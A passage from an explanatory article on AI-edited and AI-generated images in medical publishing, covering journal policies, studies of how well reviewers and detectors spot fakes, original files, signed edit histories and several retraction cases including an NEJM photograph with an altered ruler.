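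Noise reduction is harder to classify because the same software can be used during an examination or afterward to improve the image. If a hospital scanner used AI to remove noise while forming an image, Elsevier would allow it as a research method, provided the authors named the tool, its version and its maker. Elsevier would forbid using the same software on a finished scan to make it look better in print, even if the two pictures came out identical.

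The distinction makes some sense, though it seems arbitrary. In the first case, the doctors diagnosed the patient from the cleaned-up image, so readers see what the doctors saw. In the second, readers see a picture that nobody used to treat the patient.

The summaries of the JAMA Network's guidance differ on this case. RheumNow describes an exception for any formally disclosed research method, which would probably cover the scanner. Editage says the exception covers only studies of the AI tool itself, which would exclude the scanner. Authors with such a scan should check the guidance itself.

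Disclosure alone works badly for noise reduction. Readers of a legend that mentions it would know that a spot might be false, like the lesions in the PET scan, but they couldn't tell which one. Printing the unprocessed scan beside the processed one would help much more.

### Replaced backgrounds and covered faces

The JAMA Network lets authors replace a background with a solid colour, which removes more of the original photograph than moving a ruler does. The exception is reasonable because a plain blue background does not look like part of the scene, whereas readers could not tell that a generated hospital table had never existed.

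The edit carries some risk because software has to separate the object from the background, and it could easily trim the thin end of a bronchial cast. Editage also specifies that the background must have no clinical relevance. A ruler has clinical relevance even if it lies well away from the casts, so this exception would not have allowed Wang and Mu to replace theirs with a tidier one.

Covering a patient's face raises the opposite problem, because the edit protects the patient. A plain black box hides part of the picture without adding anything, and readers can see exactly where it is. If an AI tool found the face and drew the box, a strict reading of Elsevier's policy would forbid it, since the authors would have used AI to alter a patient image. That would be silly, because they could draw the same box by hand in seconds and the picture would be no more truthful.

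Replacing the face with an AI-generated one might hide the patient's identity while keeping the picture natural, which would appeal to a doctor who wants to show a rash on the cheek. But the software would have to invent skin next to the rash, or perhaps redraw the rash itself. BMJ's editors could consider such a picture if the authors disclosed the edit. Elsevier and the JAMA Network would forbid it, and their position is stronger because readers would be studying skin that isn't real. The doctor could instead crop the photograph or ask for the patient's consent to show the face.

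Doctors should also consider that many AI tools run on an outside company's servers, so using one to hide a patient's face may mean first sending that company the unedited photograph. Elsevier tells authors to check a tool's terms and to take particular care with personally identifiable data.

In these cases, what the edit did to the picture matters more than whether the software counts as AI. A sensible rule for clinical photographs would forbid authors to generate, move or remove anything in the subject or its scale, by any method. It would allow uniform adjustments, plain backgrounds and visible masks if authors disclosed them. This is close to the JAMA Network's position, but it would also cover a ruler that somebody moved in the image without using AI. AI processing inside the camera or scanner would remain a borderline case, which authors should describe if they know about it.

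### Keeping the original and every version

Whether a journal bans AI edits or requires disclosure, its editors need records to check the picture against. Monnerat told authors to treat images as evidence and to keep the raw files, the prompts, the edited versions and "a record of every change". With the prompts and versions, editors could compare what the authors asked the software to do with what it did. Elsevier gives similar advice about AI use in general, and suggests that authors save their prompts and the tool's outputs and logs.

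Such a record takes little effort to keep at the time but is often impossible to reconstruct later. If Wang and Mu saved their prompts and edited versions, they could still explain how the numbers on the ruler came to be wrong.

Journals could also request the original file of every clinical photograph, whether or not the authors report an edit. Editors would then have a reference copy before publication instead of after a complaint, and the policy would not depend on authors knowing what counts as AI. Originals may show a patient's face or contain hidden data such as the date and place, so journals would have to store them securely and could not always publish them. Privacy would rarely be a serious obstacle for a photograph of casts beside a ruler.

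## Who can catch an altered clinical image

Original files help expose an altered image only if someone looks at them. Wang and Mu say NEJM has their original files, but the first public warning about the jumbled ruler came from a PubPeer commenter after publication. People who want journals to catch such images sooner disagree about where the check should happen.

Editors and peer reviewers could examine images more closely. Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *When expertise fails*, want dermatologists to learn how to check pictures for signs of AI. This needs no new equipment, and it would have been enough to catch the Beijing ruler, because reviewers could have found the fault by counting. But it takes reviewers' time, and people looking for fakes also mistake genuine pictures for them.

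Software could screen every submission instead. In *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, Gosselin (2025) called for detectors trained specifically on scientific images. A program can check thousands of images a day and applies the same test regardless of the author's reputation. But someone still has to investigate every image it flags, and most of those may be genuine.

In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that journals should require uncropped raw images at submission. An editor could then compare the raw image with the submitted one, without needing to be skilled at spotting fakes. This would mean extra work for every honest author, and journals would have to store files that may identify patients.

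Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give a fairly clear idea of how much the first two approaches can achieve.

### How well people spot fakes

Luo and colleagues' study is one of the most relevant to the Beijing case because it tested edits to real pictures. On 29 April 2026, coincidentally the day of the NEJM retraction, they used ChatGPT Images 2.0 to alter 52 genuine images from 16 published studies. Some showed protein bands (western blots), and the others showed tumours grown under the skin of laboratory animals. Each edit changed the apparent result of the experiment but preserved the original's look.

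Twenty-four researchers, all with doctorates, more than five years' experience and regular work as peer reviewers, judged the 52 fakes and the 52 originals. They were right 50.5% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They called 38.5% of the altered images fake and the same share of the originals, so their suspicion of an image was no evidence that it had been altered.

Luo and colleagues typically needed five to ten attempts per image and discarded the failures, so they measured how hard a good fake is to spot, not how often an AI editor produces one. They might well have discarded an image of a ruler with its numbers out of order.

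Radiologists did only slightly better with X-rays. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mixed 320 genuine chest X-rays of sick patients with 1,280 made by AI. The AI model made half of the fakes from a written description alone. For the other half, it also received a healthy person's X-ray and added the disease to it.

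Four radiologists caught 56.1% of the wholly generated X-rays but only 34.0% of those built on a real one, and they wrongly called 7.6% of the genuine X-rays fake. Fakes built on a real X-ray were probably harder to catch because the original gives the software believable anatomy and texture to work from, leaving fewer mistakes for a doctor to find. Adding pneumonia to a healthy chest is a much bigger change than moving a ruler, so a small edit would presumably be even harder to spot, unless it damaged something easy to check, such as a row of numbers.

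Doctors are also worse at spotting fake images when nobody has warned them, and peer reviewers normally get no warning. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study of 17 radiologists in six countries and 264 X-rays, half of them wholly generated by AI. The radiologists first rated the technical quality of images made with ChatGPT, without knowing what the study was about. When the researchers then asked if they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% identified AI-generated images. Once they knew that some of the X-rays were fake, their average accuracy was 75%, with individual scores from 58% to 92%.

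Years of experience made no difference in that study, but in Shapiro and colleagues' test, which used photographs, experienced doctors seemed to do worse. Shapiro and colleagues showed 31 dermatologists three genuine photographs and one AI-generated picture of vitiligo, a disease that leaves white patches on the skin. Eight of the nine trainees identified the fake, compared with eight of the 22 experienced doctors. All three leading vitiligo specialists thought it was real.

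The study used only one fake picture, so it cannot show that expertise is a handicap, and the researchers did not claim that it did. Shapiro and colleagues' accuracy figures also imply that the doctors called a genuine photograph fake in 52 of 93 judgements (56%). Even the trainees did so in 12 of 27 (44%).

After the researchers revealed that the picture was fake, all three specialists pointed out that the patient's hair had kept its colour where the skin had turned white. In real vitiligo, the hair there often turns white too. The specialists had the knowledge to catch the fake but had not used it when asked whether the picture was real. Journals could therefore ask reviewers narrower questions. For the Beijing photograph, a lung specialist could have named the airway each branch of the casts came from, and an editor could have read the ruler's markings aloud.

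Some doctors catch more fakes only because they are quicker to call any image fake. In *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, two dermatologists, both co-authors of the study, judged whether 200 pictures of skin cancer were real or fake. One caught 91% of the fakes but called 49% of the genuine pictures fake. The other caught only 54% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 30% of the genuine pictures. At these rates, a journal that relied on the first dermatologist to screen images would wrongly flag about half of the genuine ones.

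How easily a fake is caught also depends on the kind of AI model that made it. *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images* reports that gastroenterologists recognised nearly all the fakes from an older type of generator, but mistook more than three quarters of those from diffusion models, which start from random noise, for real or lightly modified images. Advice based on older fakes may therefore be of little use to reviewers. The lead researcher of the RSNA study said that fake X-rays "often look too perfect", with overly smooth bones and symmetrical lungs. The commenter who found the Beijing casts too even in colour used the same reasoning, which may work for X-rays but is much less reliable for images of soot.

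### How well software spots wholly generated images

In May 2026, the detection vendor AI or Not (2026) announced that its tool had caught 100% of the synthetic X-rays in a set released by the researchers behind the RSNA study, with 95% accuracy overall. The company called the test independent, but it was reporting on its own product.

Tests by researchers who don't sell detectors have had less favorable results. Gosselin ran three free online detectors on 48 western blots made with ChatGPT and 48 genuine ones from 2015, before image generators were in common use.

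| Detector | AI-made blots missed, out of 48 | Genuine blots flagged, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Is It AI? | 2 | 22 |
| Hive Moderation | 39 | 6 |
| Illuminarty | 14 | 28 |

Is It AI? looks useful until one asks what would happen at a real journal, where fakes are presumably much rarer than one in two. The share of flagged images that are really fake is

s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p)),

where s is the share of fakes the detector catches, f is the share of genuine images it flags, and p is the share of all images that are fake. Suppose that one image in 200 is fake, which is one of the scenarios Gosselin considered. Among 10,000 images, 50 would be fake, and Is It AI? would catch about 48 of them. It would also flag about 4,560 genuine images. Only about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

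The same arithmetic applies to people. If Wang and colleagues' radiologists judged 10,000 X-rays and 50 were AI edits of real ones, they would catch about 17 of the edits and wrongly flag about 750 unaltered X-rays. In practice they would probably flag fewer, because four fifths of the X-rays in the experiment were fake, which may have made them suspicious.

Nobody knows what share of submitted images are fake, so these figures are illustrations, not forecasts. But a detector must raise very few false alarms before a journal can act on its results, and none of Gosselin's three came close.

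Some detectors make the opposite error and accept nearly every image as real. *SciFigDetect* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine existing detectors on scientific figures made with Nano Banana Pro and GPT-image-1.5. The figures were diagrams and experimental results, not photographs of patients. The best detector caught about 15% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 11% of the real figures. Several others caught fewer than 3% of the fakes.

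Training detectors on scientific figures helped, but mostly with fakes from the image generator used in training. One detector that Hu and colleagues trained on Nano Banana's output scored 97.57% on fakes from that model and 28.40% on fakes from OpenAI's model. A journal using such software would have to update it for every popular new generator and would always be somewhat behind.

### How well software spots edits to real pictures

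Authors are probably more likely to tidy a real photograph than to invent one, so detectors need to catch edits. Luo and colleagues also ran three commercial detectors on their altered blots and tumour pictures. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine image. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

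AI or Not's tool did best, scoring 0.790. Is It AI? scored 0.733 and Illuminarty 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. AI or Not's score is far from the perfect catch rate the company announced for X-rays. The two results may both be right, because the company tested wholly generated images, while Luo and colleagues tested edits to real ones and used a different measure. But an editor who bought the tool because of the company's figure would expect too much of it.

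*Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test on everyday photographs. The researchers trained detectors only on wholly generated images, then tested them on more than 337,000 edited images and about 30,000 genuine ones. On one of the three image collections, their best detector reached an AUC of 0.86, while five older detectors scored between 0.47 and 0.64.

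The new detectors worked reliably when an edit covered a medium or large area, or when the editing tool had regenerated the picture. The size of the edits probably helped them a good deal in that collection, because for most of the tools used to make it, the edited area averaged 56% of the image, much more than a ruler would normally take up.

Pandolfini and colleagues note that chat-based tools often regenerate a picture by default. A detector would have had a fair chance of flagging Wang and Mu's photograph if they used such a tool, and a lower chance if their tool redrew only the strip around the ruler. The detector would therefore have been most useful in the more worrying case, where the casts had changed too. But the editors would have learned from a flag only that the picture contained AI-generated content, which the authors later admitted, and not whether the casts had changed.

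A detector that marks the altered area would help more. Nandi and Natarajan (2026) describe one for biomedical images in *Rescind*. It looks for duplicated, inserted and removed regions. They report that it outperformed earlier systems on their own collection and on existing collections. These are the developers' own results, and their collection consists of research images, so a journal would want an independent test on clinical photographs before relying on it.

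For now, editors can reasonably use software to help decide which pictures to examine first, but it is not good enough to justify rejecting a picture or accusing an author. Luo and colleagues concluded much the same about the tools they tested.

### What original files can prove

Fakes are much easier to spot beside a genuine image. Wang and colleagues showed each radiologist the fakes they had missed that were made from real X-rays, pairing each with a genuine X-ray of the same disease. The radiologists picked out the fake 79.1% of the time for OpenAI's model and 84.4% for Google's, compared with 50% for guessing. The genuine X-ray was not the one the fake had been made from, so an editor who has the original has an easier job, and can also use the pixel comparison to find differences too small to see.

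The original camera file of the Beijing photograph would show where the ruler lay, what its numbers were and how many branches the casts had. The file usually also contains metadata (hidden details such as the date, time and camera model), which an editor can check against the hospital's account.

Metadata is weak evidence by itself because people can change it and software often deletes it. Luo and colleagues suggest that editorial staff should immediately flag images without it. Missing metadata is a reasonable basis for asking a question, but many honestly submitted images would also be flagged. Wang and colleagues, for example, removed patients' names, record numbers and dates of birth from their X-rays, as their duty to the patients required, before exporting them as ordinary picture files.

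The bigger limit is that a file can be genuine while the story around it is false. An editor can check the story against the medical records, but those can be false too. The "Tin Man syndrome" report described a man with his heart in his abdomen. Its author gave reporters what he said were the patient's file, ethics approval, a letter from the hospital and a consent form, according to The Scientist. He later said someone else had supplied the paperwork for the fake case to ruin the authors' careers.

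Mu said that NEJM has all the original images, but in the published quotations he did not say whether the authors sent them with the submission or only after the complaint. If the editors had them from the start, they published a ruler with jumbled numbers while holding a file that would have explained it. Requiring originals does little unless the journal also pays someone to check them against the submitted images.

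### What signed edit histories can prove

A signed edit history, which technology companies call content credentials, is meant to make a file's past easier to check. When the camera saves a photograph, it calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the file does, and signs it with a secret digital key. A program that supports the system adds its own signed entry each time someone edits the picture, such as a record that an AI tool changed it. Anyone can later use the matching public key to check that the signatures are valid and that the file still matches its hash.

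If everything matches, an editor knows which device or program signed the file and that nobody has altered it since the last signature. Ordinary metadata is less reliable because anyone can rewrite it without leaving a trace. A signed history would also reveal edits that authors honestly forgot to disclose. If the Beijing photograph had carried one, the editors could have seen the AI edit when the file arrived, even though the authors did not mention it.

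But the history would probably not have settled the argument about the casts, because an entry recording the use of an AI tool does not show which pixels the tool redrew. The editors would still have needed the earlier version, either stored with the history or sent by the authors.

A valid signature does not show that a picture is medically accurate, because a camera will also sign a photograph of the wrong patient. A missing history proves even less, since many cameras don't create one and exporting or uploading a picture can remove it. If journals treated every unsigned photograph as suspect, they would mostly penalize doctors with older phones.

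Hospitals may be able to adopt such systems sooner for scans than for photographs, because they control the scanners. The RSNA press release recommends that the equipment automatically attach a signature identifying the technologist when it takes an image. Wang and colleagues recommend digital signatures, hash checks and logs of every transfer. Most of these measures do not cover a doctor who photographs a specimen with a phone during an emergency, so for pictures like the Beijing one, requiring the original file is more realistic.

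### Five cases and who noticed

The table compares the Beijing photograph with four other medical or biological papers that had a false image.

| Case | What was false | Role of AI | Who raised the alarm in public | Would original files have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM eye photograph, 2019 | Where the picture came from | None reported | An eye specialist who had seen it before | Probably, since a copier is unlikely to have the camera's file |
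| Frontiers rat figure, 2024 | The anatomy and the labels | The authors disclosed it | Readers | No, because there was no original |
| "Tin Man syndrome", 2025 | The patient | None reported | Readers who look for fraud | Perhaps, if the editors had demanded the X-ray files from the hospital |
| Journal of Translational Medicine paper, 2025 | Experimental data and figures | Readers suspected it; the university did not say | Readers | Yes, the university checked the raw data |
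| NEJM bronchial casts, 2026 | The ruler, by the authors' account | The authors admitted it afterwards | A PubPeer commenter | Yes |

The two oldest cases in the table needed no AI. Retraction Watch reported that the eye photograph was a copy, and the X-rays in the Tin Man report apparently came from a 2015 April Fools' joke about a condition of the same name. The journal Medicine retracted that report and five other papers by the same corresponding author on 22 August 2025, a week after Retraction Watch wrote about the report. He stands by the other five. An AI-image detector would not have helped in either case, but a search for earlier copies of the pictures might have.

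The rat figure is the only one of the five that was disclosed as AI-made from the start. Popular Science's *A ridiculous AI-generated rat penis made it into a peer-reviewed journal* described a cartoon rat with impossibly large genitals and labels such as "testtomcels". The authors had named the AI tool, Midjourney, next to the figure, as the publisher's rules required. Frontiers said that a reviewer had asked for changes to the figures before publication and that the authors had not responded, but the journal published the paper anyway.

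The fourth case looks most like the Beijing one, because it also began with a ruler. In November 2026, Chinese readers complained about a study of microplastics and cancer of the upper throat, which the Journal of Translational Medicine had put online the previous December. 熊 and 冯 (2026), in *医学实验图片疑似AI生成？*, checked the paper for the Beijing News and confirmed what the readers had seen. On two pages, rulers beside the experimental samples had 12 small divisions to the centimetre instead of ten. The authors' address gave the province as "Human" instead of "Hunan", and their postcode ended in a letter instead of a digit. Readers suspected that AI had made the pictures.

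Central South University, whose hospital employed the lead authors, published the findings of its inquiry on 19 November. *中南大学通报附属医院AI论文争议* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal Sina (新浪网), reproduces them in full. Experts examined laboratory records, raw data and submission records, and interviewed the people involved. The university found that the paper contained fabricated or altered data and figures, listed authors improperly and broke research ethics rules. It also found misconduct in two other papers.

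The university lowered the professional grades of the first and corresponding authors. It barred them from promotion, awards and recruiting graduate students for five years, and from publicly funded research for ten. It did not say that anyone had used AI or explain why the rulers had 12 divisions. 新浪网 calls the affair an AI dispute in its headline, but the use of AI is still only suspected.

An impossible ruler led to proof of fabrication in one case, and in the other to an admission that the authors had tidied a photograph. An editor who sees such a ruler needs the underlying records to tell which kind of case it is. The university checked those records and published its conclusion, but NEJM has not said what the Beijing originals show.

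Errors in a pictured ruler may expose so many authors because readers know exactly how a ruler should look. Anyone can check, without a medical degree, that a centimetre has ten millimetres and that 32 comes before 33. The anatomy of a soot-filled airway has no such obvious rules, so an AI tool could make a similar mistake there without anyone noticing.

Readers raised the public alarm in all five cases. That does not prove they are better than editors at spotting bad pictures, because outsiders normally don't hear about the ones a reviewer stops before publication. The cases show only that editors and reviewers let some fairly obvious problems through.

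### Counting AI-made papers

Tangermann treated the Beijing photograph as part of a flood of shoddy AI-generated work. He mentioned invented references as one example, and other journalists and editors have raised similar concerns. The NEJM item is an odd example because, by the authors' account, two doctors treated a real patient, took a real photograph and used AI for one edit. Tangermann makes a better point when he asks what other changes go unnoticed if moving a ruler can cause such a mess. But he is then asking about careless editing by real doctors, which a journal would handle differently from large numbers of invented papers.

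Four of the five cases also don't fit well with the story that AI-generated images are flooding journals. Two involved no known AI, one involved an admitted edit to a photograph, and one involved fabrication by means the university did not specify. Only the rat paper clearly contained figures made entirely by AI, and its authors had disclosed this. Five well-known cases are a poor sample, since reporters choose stories that are strange or involve famous journals.

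Li, Li and Ding (2025), in *Characteristics of retracted articles with computer-aided or computer-generated content*, found 1,743 medical papers in Retraction Watch's database that journals had retracted for such content. The papers had 8,372 authors in 66 countries. Publications peaked in 2022 and retractions in 2023.

The dates suggest that many of these retractions had little to do with today's AI tools. OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022, so most papers published that year must have been produced without it. Many of the retracted papers came from one publisher, Hindawi, especially its Journal of Healthcare Engineering. The 2023 peak may therefore reflect Hindawi's clean-up as much as a change in authors' behaviour.

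The category is also broad, covering both "computer-aided" and "computer-generated" content, and the researchers' summary does not separate text from images. An invented paper of machine-written nonsense could count the same as a real case with one altered photograph, so nobody could use the total to estimate how many clinical pictures authors have edited with AI.

The count leaves out papers that journals corrected rather than retracted, such as the review of quantum technology with faulty AI-made figures, and papers whose problems nobody has noticed. It also lags, because the journals took an average of 545 days to retract a paper. At that pace, a paper published on the same day as the Beijing photograph, which NEJM retracted in 11 days, would not be retracted until October 2027.

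Li and colleagues' figures therefore do not show whether AI-altered clinical photographs are common. The detection experiments make the small number of known cases hard to interpret as well. If experienced reviewers do no better than chance at spotting well-made edits, few cases would come to light even if such edits were common.
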